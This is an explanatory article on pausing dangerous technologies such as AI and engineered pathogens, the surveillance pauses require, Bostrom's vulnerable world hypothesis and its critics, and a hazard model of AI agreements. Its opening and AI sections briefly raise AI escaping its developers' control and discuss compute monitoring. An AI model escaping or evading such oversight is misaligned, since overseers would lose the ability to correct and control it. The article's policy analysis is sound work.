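# Pausing dangerous technologies and the surveillance it takes: benefits, costs and safeguards

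## What does it mean to pause a technology, and why does surveillance come into it?

Some technologies could do irreparable harm. An engineered virus might kill a large share of humanity, or an artificial intelligence (AI) might escape the control of the people who built it. The worst cases carry existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. People can respond to such dangers by building defences, or by pausing, slowing or giving up work on the technology. Holding a technology back fails if somebody carries on in secret, so a proposal to halt one is nearly always partly a proposal to watch people, machines or materials.

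Pausing a technology delays whatever good it would have done. The surveillance used to enforce the pause costs money and reduces privacy and, in the worst case, political freedom. Supporters of particular pauses think the danger is large enough to justify these harms. Opponents doubt that a pause would hold, or expect the enforcement to be worse than the danger.

### Kinds of restraint

In 2023, a group of forecasters, researchers and activists debated online whether to pause AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's survey of the exchange, quotes one participant, David Manheim, who was most surprised by how misleading the terms were. He thought many opponents were attacking something that the supporters had not proposed.

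A pause is a temporary stop to a defined kind of research, development or use. In the best-known example, more than 1,100 people signed a request in March 2023 for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 model for at least six months (Fortune, 2023). The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, explained that the request applied to only a very small number of developers and did not cover other AI research or products already on the market.

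A moratorium is a pause formally declared by scientists, a state or a treaty, with or without an end date. The signatories of 2023 wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused to stop. A moratorium meant to be temporary can become permanent. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the online debate, cited the ban on above-ground nuclear tests as an example.

In a slowdown, development continues but is deliberately slower, as when a company trains a new model every year although it could train one every few months. AI executives who called for this in 2026 described it as pacing. When there are rivals, a slowdown has different consequences from a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agreements, models a race between a leader and a follower. A leader that advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research loses its lead unless it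 finishes first. Even a slowdown that preserves the lead shortens the time the follower later needs to catch up. If both sides pause capability work and continue only with safety research, neither loses ground to the other.

Relinquishment means giving up a line of technology for good. The United States did this with biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. Bill Joy (2000) took that decision as his model in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He explained that the United States gave up the weapons because they would take an enormous effort to create, and rogue states or terrorists could then copy them easily.

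Differential technological development is the policy of slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Climate policy works this way when governments favour wind and solar power over coal. The policy works by changing the order in which technologies arrive, so nobody has to stop any of them altogether.

Pauses can take several forms, which differ mainly in what ends them. Astral Codex Ten distinguishes a simple pause, which ends on a fixed date, from a surgical pause, which begins just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts about as long as the careful developers' lead over the careless ones. A regulatory pause lasts until governments have set up an agency able to examine new models. A total stop has no planned end. These forms require very different monitoring. A single leading laboratory could in theory carry out a surgical pause alone by using up its lead, although it would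 have to know how large that lead was and how close AI was to becoming dangerous. A total stop has to bind everyone, including states that never agreed to it.

### Why a rule needs somebody to watch

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked for a "verifiable" pause, but Fortune observed that it did not explain how the verification would work. Verification means checking whether the other parties keep an agreement, and without it a rule restrains only those who would have behaved well anyway.

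Suppose a laboratory would gain G by breaking a pause and lose F if inspectors caught it, which they would do with probability p. If the laboratory cares only about the expected payoff, breaking the pause is worthwhile whenever G is greater than p × F. If the gain is 10 billion dollars and the penalty is 20 billion, inspectors need at least an even chance of catching the violation to deter the laboratory. Larger penalties can make up for weak detection only up to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and no fine deters a person who wants the catastrophe. The authorities have to stop such a person before the prohibited act is carried out, which is called preventive policing.

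A breakout is a party's secret or sudden return to development that an agreement prohibits. Surveillance needs to be likely to detect a breakout, and to detect it early, because discovering it is of little use once the party has what it wanted. If honest parties suspect that a rival could break out unnoticed, they have a reason to leave the agreement early, even when the rival is keeping to it.

Joy argued that the harder it is to tell a forbidden activity from legitimate ones, the harder it is to verify that nobody is doing it. He considered nuclear technology a fairly easy case in 1945, because its military and commercial uses were reasonably separable and instruments could easily detect the radioactivity from a test. Violations are much harder for an inspector to detect when ordinary companies use the same technology for ordinary products.

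How many innocent people come under observation depends on what a monitor watches. Watching materials affects the fewest. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce, and an inspector who tracks the metal needs to know almost nothing about anybody's private life.

States can also enforce a pause by controlling the machines a technology depends on. Participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed that states would enforce an AI pause at home by monitoring high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export those chips to countries that didn't join the pause. In biology, the equivalent machine is the DNA synthesiser, which builds genetic material to order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), suggested that a small number of closely monitored providers could sell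 DNA synthesis as a service, so that machines wouldn't be available to just anyone.

The level above machines is sites, such as laboratories, factories and data centres. Inspecting them exposes trade secrets as well as violations, and Joy expected companies to accept inspections only with new protections for their intellectual property. The next level is professionals. Bostrom mentions background checks and monitoring of staff in some types of biological laboratory, and licences to discourage amateurs from altering organisms at home. Joy wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations by colleagues "even at high personal cost", which would make scientists part of the monitoring system.

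Targeted monitoring covers specified materials, machines, sites or professionals. The broadest kind of monitoring, mass surveillance, covers the whole population without prior suspicion of any individual.

How intrusive a government's surveillance must be depends on the scarcest thing a violator needs. If that is a rare metal or a specialised machine, inspectors can track it. If a violator needs only knowledge and common equipment, the government has to watch people instead. This possibility lies behind Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the claim that some level of technology will very probably bring devastation unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger.

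### Where AI stands on the ladder

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. In training, computers create or improve the model by repeatedly adjusting these numbers until it does well at its tasks. Inference is running an existing model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Both use compute, the capacity of specialised chips to do arithmetic, which engineers measure in single operations (FLOP) or as the equivalent number of some reference chip. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but was surpassed long ago. Many proposals for a pause stem from worry about a further stage, superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work.

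Training a frontier model takes a large concentration of chips running for weeks or months. Monitors can look for something that large, which is why the proposals of 2023 defined the forbidden models by their training compute. Running a finished model (inference) is harder to restrict, because anyone who holds the model file can copy it, and each copy runs on a small fraction of the hardware that trained it. The same chips can do both jobs, so monitors cannot tell from a count of chips whether they are training a model or running one.

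The amount of hardware a violator needs also shrinks with time, because algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in training methods, lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Astral Codex Ten imagines a government that allows only heavily regulated companies to own a computer bigger than a laptop. In 2023 nobody could train a good model on a laptop, or even on a cluster of them. But training methods grow more efficient every year and laptops improve too, so at some point, perhaps decades away, a laptop would be enough. The government would then have to accept that the pause was over or restrict everybody's computers, which would extend enforcement from large machines to the whole population even though the prohibition hadn't changed.

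### Joy and Kurzweil

People were arguing about whether restraint needs intolerable policing before any of these systems existed. In the autumn of 1998 Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book about a future in which people merge with machines and become nearly immortal. Joy thought the book understated the dangers, and his growing alarm led him to write the essay that *Wired* magazine published in April 2000.

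He was writing about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, or GNR. He thought self-replication set them apart, because an organism or tiny machine that copies itself can multiply beyond anyone's control, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large programmes. With the new technologies, small groups would be able to cause mass destruction through knowledge alone. Companies were also developing them for profit, which made them harder to confine to government laboratories.

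Joy considered the alternatives before he asked for a halt. He thought emigration into space would leave most people behind, and that the same troubles might follow the emigrants. He also rejected defensive shields. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy answered that it might attack the biosphere itself. He therefore proposed relinquishing dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

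Joy acknowledged that enforcement would require a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but "on an unprecedented scale", and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action. He still thought the problem could be solved. The precedent was weaker than he suggested, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 set up no inspectorate. And if knowledge alone is enough to cause the disaster, as Joy himself argued, inspectors who visit facilities may find nothing there.

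Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy in October in *Promise and Peril*. He shared Joy's fears about self-replication and often defended their plausibility against sceptics. He also accepted relinquishment "at the right level", but disagreed with Joy about how broad that level should be. He favoured fine-grained prohibitions, such as a proposed guideline against building machines able to replicate in the natural environment. He thought giving up all of nanotechnology was impossible, because it resulted from a trend towards smaller parts throughout industry. He argued that trying to do so would deprive the sick of treatments and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

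Kurzweil still included computer-assisted surveillance by the police in his list of safeguards, along with regulators and technical defences. He said intelligence agencies already used automated word-spotting on a substantial flow of telephone calls. He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences could keep up, putting their damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. The comparison is shaky, as he partly admitted, because computer viruses seldom kill anyone, but he thought a deadlier threat would prompt a far stronger response.

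Kurzweil made his sharpest objection later, at a panel in Washington in December 2001 where Joy also spoke. He said that a halt would need a "Brave New World type of totalitarian government", as recorded in the Foresight Institute's *Panel discussion on GNR technologies held in Washington, D.C.* In a prepared statement to Congress, published in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he argued that nanotechnology was advancing on hundreds of fronts, so nobody could relinquish it without relinquishing essentially all technology. Only a totalitarian state, he reasoned, could compel that. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another early reply to Joy, calls relinquishment a utopian fantasy that coercive enforcement would turn into a "frightening dystopia".

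Kurzweil is right that a ban on a technology must reach into everything if that technology is inseparable from the rest of industry. This conclusion does not apply to a technology that depends on a scarce, traceable input, and Kurzweil's own support for narrow prohibitions assumes that some technologies can be banned separately. Much of the later argument is therefore about the facts of particular technologies. The old positions returned almost unchanged in the 2023 debate, when Nora Belrose argued that a successful AI treaty would involve some degree of global tyranny. Manheim replied that most treaties do some good and that none so far had led to global tyranny.

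### Three quantities

Joy and Kurzweil were both weighing the danger that a halt removes (D), the benefits it delays (B) and the harm done by enforcing it (H). If all three are measured on a common scale, a pause is worth having when D is greater than B + H. Nobody can put firm numbers on these, but people can use the inequality to find where they disagree. Someone who shares all of Joy's fears can still reject his remedy if they think B + H is greater than D.

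The danger removed is the fall in the probability of catastrophe multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be. It can be much smaller than the danger itself. Joy thought it quite likely that machines able to assemble objects molecule by molecule would become possible within twenty years. Nobody has built one, so a worldwide ban in 2000 would have removed little of that danger by now. The danger removed can even be negative. In one calibration of the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where the follower keeps racing, limits that make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe make a catastrophe more likely overall.

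The benefits that a pause delays are easy to overlook, because the people who lose them seldom know it. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that their treatments had been cancelled. Astral Codex Ten similarly credits American drug regulation with safe medicines but blames its unnecessary delays for hundreds of thousands of deaths. Some of the delayed benefits are protections against threats. Kurzweil told Congress that developers of antiviral drugs must satisfy regulators at every step, while a bioterrorist need not.

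The harms of enforcement range from the cost of inspectors and the loss of privacy to conflict between states and, at the extreme, lasting tyranny, an oppressive regime that can prevent its own removal indefinitely. Removing more of the danger tends to increase these harms, because closer monitoring catches more violators but also intrudes on more people who have done nothing wrong. The cost of monitoring also affects whether there is an agreement at all. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two AI powers and finds that halving this cost lets them sustain cooperation through month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The exact month depends on the model's assumptions and deserves little trust. It is easier to believe that costlier monitoring makes cooperation harder, because a government has little reason to stay in an agreement that costs more to check than it is worth.

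## Why might a technology justify watching everyone?

The best-known argument for watching whole populations comes from Bostrom, who asked what would happen to a world in which almost anybody could destroy a city. Nearly all the claims in his argument are conditional, and a reader who skips the conditions will mistake it for a plain recommendation of a surveillance state.

### The urn and the easy bomb

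Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks this is luck, because people have not been especially careful about what they draw, and he adds that they cannot put a ball back.

Bostrom's main illustration is an altered history he calls "easy nukes", in which a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that a bomb needs metals that are very hard to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons.

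Szilard would have struggled to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, because few would listen without a reason and giving the reason would spread the secret. Even if he persuaded the American government to close every physics department, the expelled students would wonder what was so dangerous, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. The government could try to confiscate the ingredients instead, but no civilisation can do without metal, and broken glass would remain on the ground for generations.

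In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, the destruction of a few cities leads to paid informants, police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and execution on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb. Either way, intense surveillance comes too late to save the first cities, and much of his later argument is about whether it could come sooner.

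### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is his name for the present world order, which he defines by three features:

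- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
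- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In a population of eight billion, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and output recovered most of the loss within a few years.

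Bostrom deliberately set this threshold below human extinction. He reasons that even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, but it also weakens the case for surveillance that rests on it. Humanity could recover from many of the disasters the hypothesis covers, whereas lasting tyranny, one of the possible harms of surveillance, is by definition hard to recover from.

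The hypothesis also includes no timeline, so someone could accept it and still expect the first black ball to be five hundred years away. Bostrom calls the question of whether it is true open and gives no probability, but he says it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability, such as easy nukes, a technology is so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause devastation. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and cannot be deterred. He cites no survey or crime statistics for the figure. In a population of eight billion, it would mean more than 8,000 people. Several hundred of them acting separately could destroy several hundred cities.

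The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to count. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would count. A pathogen that killed billions from a single release certainly would, even if it took the same five people a year to make, because only one team in the world would have to succeed.

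In what Bostrom calls a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it, even if they aren't fanatics. By the mid-1960s each superpower had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and strike back, many of them on submarines, so neither could gain by striking first. Bostrom imagines a "safe first strike" world in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Each side would know that whoever attacked first would survive largely unharmed, so fear of the other attacking first could be enough to start a war.

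In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do something slightly harmful because they benefit from it, and the harm adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide and temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C.

The last kind, Type-0, is an accident that nobody foresaw. In 1954 American scientists predicted that their Castle Bravo bomb test would yield 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Twelve years earlier, physicists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and happened to be right. Bostrom's purest example is "surprising strangelets", where a physics experiment unexpectedly sets off a reaction that converts the planet into a different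 form of matter. To distinguish Type-0 from a race between rivals, he adds the condition that the people involved would have gone ahead even if they had been perfectly coordinated, because they thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

Surveillance is the main remedy for only one of these, as the table shows.

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 (easy nukes) | Essential | Also essential if any state refuses to police its own people |
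| Type-2a (safe first strike) | Little direct help, and may make conflict between states worse | Essential |
| Type-2b (worse global warming) | Usually unnecessary, since authorities can penalise polluters afterwards | Essential if some states leave the effort to others |
| Type-0 (surprising strangelets) | No help while nobody knows of the danger | Useful only once somebody suspects the danger and others have to wait |

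One exception is Bostrom's "runaway mob", a Type-2b case in which a growing crowd kills everyone who refuses to join it. A state would need strong surveillance powers here because it could not wait until afterwards to act. Easy nukes and a lethal pathogen call for both surveillance and global governance. If one malicious release could kill billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

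Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligence as a possible case of Type-2a. A leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Under his scheme, the remedy is an agreement that binds a few powerful actors, and watching everyone would help little. AI would become a Type-1 problem only if a catastrophic system could run on equipment that ordinary people own.

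### Four ways out

The hypothesis predicts devastation only if technology keeps advancing and all three features of the present order persist. People could therefore prevent the devastation by restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, building extremely effective preventive policing, or establishing effective global governance. Bostrom expects little from the first two as general solutions.

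Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology because people almost everywhere would have to stop inventing, and the resulting permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe. He does support narrower restraint. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a cheaper and more compact method would weaken one of the main barriers to making bombs, and slightly cheaper nuclear power wouldn't make up for that. He also favours differential technological development, which means slowing harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones. He admits that this doesn't fit his metaphor of invention as drawing balls from an urn, since nobody can choose between balls that all feel alike. He therefore supposes that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their colours. Restraint of this kind gives people more time to develop protections,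 but it fails if destruction remains easier than protection however far technology advances.

Changing people's motives would reduce the risk less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many attackers an unknown technology would need in order to devastate civilisation. It might be one, fifty or several thousand. Suppose every tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) is equally likely to contain the true number. Then 8,000 potential attackers cover about 3.9 ranges (the base-10 logarithm of 8,000) and 4,000 cover about 3.6, so halving the number of attackers reduces the risk by only about 8 per cent. Bostrom's own estimate is 5 or 10 per cent. Changing motives would do more good in a Type-2a case, where a handful of governments matter. Bostrom remarks that a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that get on as well as Finland and Sweden.

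He then considers more familiar precautions. Censorship doesn't stop independent rediscovery, and controls on materials work only while the materials are scarce. Guaranteed punishment doesn't deter someone willing to die, and one cautious laboratory achieves little if reckless ones follow. These precautions can all help against particular dangers, but none is a general defence. That leaves policing and governance, which he thinks would together be enough to stabilise most vulnerabilities and make further research safe.

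### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras that face in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send a drone, an inspector or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover the room or vehicle, as they do in most buildings.

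The system automatically blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both software and human supervisors watch the officers. Encrypting private computers would not hide people's activity, because the cameras would see what they typed and read. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways somebody could use such a system.

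He writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, continuous monitoring of the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. Whether it would depends on how output is measured. Monitoring the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.08 trillion. World output that year was a little under $90 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share would have been about 1.2 per cent. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, output was roughly $135 trillion and the share about 0.8 per cent.

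The claim holds only if output per head exceeds $14,000, so in 2019 it was true only when output was measured at purchasing power parity. That measure suits the wages of local officers better than it suits cameras and data centres, which poor countries buy at world prices. By the mid-2020s output per head at market rates had also reached roughly $14,000, so the tag would take about 1 per cent of output or less by either measure, provided inflation had not raised its price.

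The $140 is an assumption about future prices, and Bostrom doesn't break it down. It would pay for very little human attention. If an officer cost $14,000 a year, the entire budget would employ one officer for every 100 wearers, with nothing left for tags or computers. An officer works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so only one would be on duty for every 420 people at any moment. Software would have to do nearly all the watching, and the scheme would work only if the software rarely raised false alarms.

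Bostrom suggests the system might even save money, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He gives no figures for these savings.

### Why build it before the danger is visible?

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to start watching everyone if they waited until somebody found a black ball.

He asks the reader to imagine that a leading biology laboratory published a paper last week, and that a blogger is now explaining how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. Authorities might have hours or days to respond, but a reliable monitoring system would take many years to build, plus the time needed to win political support. In some cases any warning could come too late, because officials could not explain the danger publicly without spreading the instructions.

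International cooperation is even slower. The superpowers feared nuclear war for decades, and everyone acknowledged the threat. Getting rid of most of the weapons would have reduced it substantially and might have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but governments achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom concedes that a greater danger might make governments more willing to cooperate, but he calls this shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilisation.

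His compromise is to build the capacity in advance and keep most of it switched off. He acknowledges that the existence of such a system would make oppression more likely, and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez (2013), who warned that cameras installed in homes for use only under warrant would be hard to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands. As a safeguard, the system could require the permission of several independent parties to operate, with each seeing only what they needed. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic, and so reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism.

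Bostrom is right that if a danger can arrive faster than the defence against it, somebody has to prepare the defence first. But people would bear the risks of a standby surveillance system as soon as it was finished, while it would serve its main purpose only if somebody invented a black ball that it could stop. Whether to build it therefore depends on how likely such an invention is in each decade compared with how likely somebody is to seize or abuse the system, and Bostrom doesn't estimate either likelihood.

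### What Bostrom does not endorse

Bostrom claims that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives people a reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not assert that the world is vulnerable or recommend the freedom tag, and he leaves open whether stronger policing and global governance would be desirable overall. Among the considerations against them, he lists despots becoming safe from rebellion, majorities persecuting unusual ways of life, and a world government that, once captured by a bad ideology, might never permit an alternative.

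This reason also supports only a capacity to suppress acts that an overwhelming majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city, and not the monitoring of tax evasion or dissent. He would start with partial measures in biology, including better tracking of key materials and equipment, stricter checks on customers and protection for whistleblowers.

Even so, some passages go further than these disclaimers suggest. He writes that civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that put mass destruction in anybody's reach. If a biological weapon could kill billions, he would regard a state that refused to monitor its citizens as a delinquent, comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refused because its constitution guaranteed privacy. He also observes that, under the hypothesis, it would be enough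 for one dominant superpower to be able to impose a solution on everyone else. Some of these arrangements are very unattractive, though he is describing what would suffice rather than approving of it.

### Is there a black ball?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018) replied to an early version of the argument in a blog post, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. Many people in the technology industry were warning that guns, germs, computer hacking and similar technologies let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but Hanson had not seen a data series that showed such a trend. He later added a remark by the writer Kevin Kelly that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also cited the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are and found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do. The index rose faster than exponentially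 up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon was only about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

This is good evidence against the claim that the world has been growing steadily more vulnerable to individuals. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, which requires only a single future discovery, not a trend. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured people that the atomic bomb would never go off. No one could see the danger until physicists understood a great deal about matter. Nielsen also calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive.

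Nielsen argues that easy catastrophes could be possible even though nature has not produced one so far. Natural processes arrange matter at random and have tried only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements, whereas a scientist who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains in a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would think the idea absurd, until they learned enough chemistry to light one that consumed everything in its path.

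None of this proves that Earth has an equivalent. Nielsen therefore proposes a rival to Bostrom's hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make their own extinction nearly inevitable, even under the present world order. He sees a range of positions between the two, and thinks people's places on that range explain much of their disagreement about governing science. He also points out that the answer depends on more than physics. Whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it meets, so a society may be able to turn a black ball grey by changing the conditions in which the technology would be used.

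Hanson's more general worry was that, as lawyers say, "bad cases make bad law". If extreme and unlikely scenarios can justify more government, equally extreme ones can justify less, and nobody knows how to weigh them. He also objected that Bostrom had looked for new benefits of strong governance but left its harms to the existing literature, although the future might bring new harms too. Bostrom can fairly answer that he stated this limit and called for the other considerations to be added. This answers the charge of bias, but anyone who wants to act on his argument still has to account for the harms.

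### Are attackers the right thing to watch for?

In the easy nukes scenario, the danger comes from identifiable people taking identifiable actions, so cameras could help. Manheim (2020), in *The fragile world hypothesis*, argued that civilisation might collapse without anyone intending it. As technology advances, systems become more complex, and a certain type of complexity makes them fragile. *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the hypothesis in a form close to Bostrom's: if development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

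The "freedom officers" who monitor people in Bostrom's surveillance scheme would have nobody to arrest if civilization collapsed from its own fragility. A global monitoring network would also be one more complex system on which everything else depended, and its failure might be the shock that triggers the collapse. Bostrom's best defense is that the vulnerable and fragile world hypotheses are compatible, and Manheim agrees, treating fragility as a possible subclass of vulnerable worlds. If fragility grows because each company or state saves money by cutting its reserves, it resembles Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, in which many actors each do a little harm, and better governance could address it. The case for surveillance against lone attackers still holds, but surveillance does nothing to reduce fragility, which competes with it for attention and money.

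In a later reply, *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, Ćirković (2025) accepts that the attackers matter and asks what produces them. He named the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. More surveillance could then create more of the people it was meant to catch, which would justify still more surveillance. He would rather limit totalitarian movements and deradicalise potential attackers.

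His main evidence is a novel, supported by scholarship on totalitarian ideology, so the size of the effect is unknown. Bostrom's calculation about motives also weakens his argument. If halving the number of attackers lowers the risk by about 8 per cent, doubling them raises it by about the same amount, and a system that stopped most attacks would more than make up for that. The vicious circle becomes serious if the surveillance is oppressive enough to embitter millions of people but fails to stop some of them from attacking, which might happen with an incomplete system.

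Ćirković also disputes Bostrom's urn metaphor. He thinks researchers could map the space of possible technologies, find the black balls and avoid developing them, much as a good car mechanic can tell which parts are likely to fail without a description of every part. If this worked, a government could restrict a few lines of research without monitoring everyone. He treats the map as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, but allows that it might fall under Bostrom's proposal for more risk assessment. The map would raise Szilard's dilemma again, because it would also help anyone who wanted a black ball, and it would be harder to keep secret the more people needed to consult it.

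### Who would speak for humanity?

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, focus less on whether the surveillance would work than on who would run it. They were responding mainly to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who proposed in 2020 that governments treat threats to humanity's survival as a security matter, much as they treat threats to the nation. They describe Bostrom's argument as the most dramatic sign so far of where that thinking can lead. Traditionally, calling something a security threat has allowed states to take exceptional measures against a close and direct danger. A risk may be distant and uncertain, and there is always another one, so exceptional measures against risks have no natural end. They also fear that whoever claimed to protect "humanity" would really be a global security elite, acting through the existing hierarchy of states and serving the powerful.

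Ćirković thinks they have misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures become more severe only in proportion to the threat. Another answer is that Bostrom restricts the measures to acts that nearly everyone condemns, and very few people anywhere want cities destroyed. These replies work fairly well for policing inside a country whose citizens can vote out the people who judge the threat, but less well between countries. If a single superpower decides that a threat is grave enough to override another nation's constitution, that nation has no vote in the decision and no way to appeal it.

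## Does slowing a dangerous technology reduce the danger?

A pause might not make anyone safer even if everyone obeyed it. Dangerous machines that already exist would keep running, and people would keep dying of diseases that the delayed technology might have cured. If nobody learned anything during the pause, the next advance would be as risky after it as before. Whether delay helps depends on where the danger comes from and what people do with the time.

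### Having a technology and advancing it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished the danger of being in a situation (state hazard) from the danger of moving to a new one (step hazard). State hazard accumulates for as long as a technology exists or is in use. Nuclear missiles on alert are an example, because each year a false alarm could start a war. Step hazard comes from each advance. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb test, for instance, misjudged its yield, and would have done so just as badly a year later if they had learned nothing more about lithium.

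A society that develops a technology at half the speed spends twice as long at every level of it, which doubles the state hazard. The step hazard stays the same because the society still takes all the same steps. Slowing down alone therefore increases the total danger. It helps only if something improves in the meantime, which in most arguments about AI is knowledge of how to make the technology safe.

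### The hazard equation

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, put these ideas into an equation in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The hazard rate λ is the chance per month that people lose control of AI or suffer some other catastrophic failure, given that this has not already happened:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The state hazard, h(F), is the monthly danger of having a model of that capability in use. Ḟ is how fast capability rises, and k(F) is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each unit added to it divides the whole hazard by e, about 2.72. A pause sets Ḟ to zero, which removes the step hazard while the pause lasts. The state hazard remains, but it shrinks as researchers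 add to S.

In Gan's example, a laboratory that spends 5 per cent of its compute on safety research gains 0.086 units of knowledge a month, or about 1.03 in a year. That year of research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36, which is a reduction of roughly 64 per cent.

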